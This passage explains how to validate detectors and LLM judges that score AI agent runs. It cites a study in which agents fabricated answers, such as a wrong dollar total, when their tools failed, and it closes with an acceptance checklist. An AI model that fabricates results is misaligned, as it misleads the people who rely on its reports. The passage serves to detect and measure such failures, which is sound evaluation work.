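*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* compared two ways of scoring the same 216 runs. Two models agreed on 67% of runs (κ = 0.58) when they sorted the agents' behaviour into categories such as retry loops, drifting off the task and fabrication. They agreed on 94% (κ = 0.91) when they checked the final answers against the known correct ones and labelled each as correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

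The second task is easier because the judge can compare the agent's answer with the correct one. A reported total of $32,000 when the right total is $48,750 leaves little room for interpretation. But a high κ shows only that the judges agreed with each other, and since both were Claude models, they may have made the same mistakes. For numerical answers, code can do the comparison, as it did on AgentOrchBench.

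Some questions require a judgement about behaviour, such as whether an agent noticed a fault. Kraishan first had a judge use three categories, which separated agents that acknowledged a problem from those that explained it away. The judge's agreement with a human was only κ = 0.47, but it rose to 0.69 when the categories were reduced to two, problem noticed or not noticed. The judge should also score clean runs without being told which runs are clean, as in Kraishan's test.

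### Acceptance checklist

Before relying on a detector, a builder should be able to answer yes to these questions:

- Did someone who had not seen the detector's rules write some of the faults?
- Does the log show that each fault changed the intended result?
- Does the report give a hit rate for each kind of fault, both temporary and persistent?
- Did the clean runs include correct results that were likely to raise an alarm?
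- Is the 95% limit on the false-alarm rate acceptable, and not just the observed rate?
- Did the detector reduce wrong answers without losing too many right ones?
- Did the scorer use known answers, and did a person check a sample of the scores?
- Has someone caused a fault in the deployed system and confirmed that the alarm went off?
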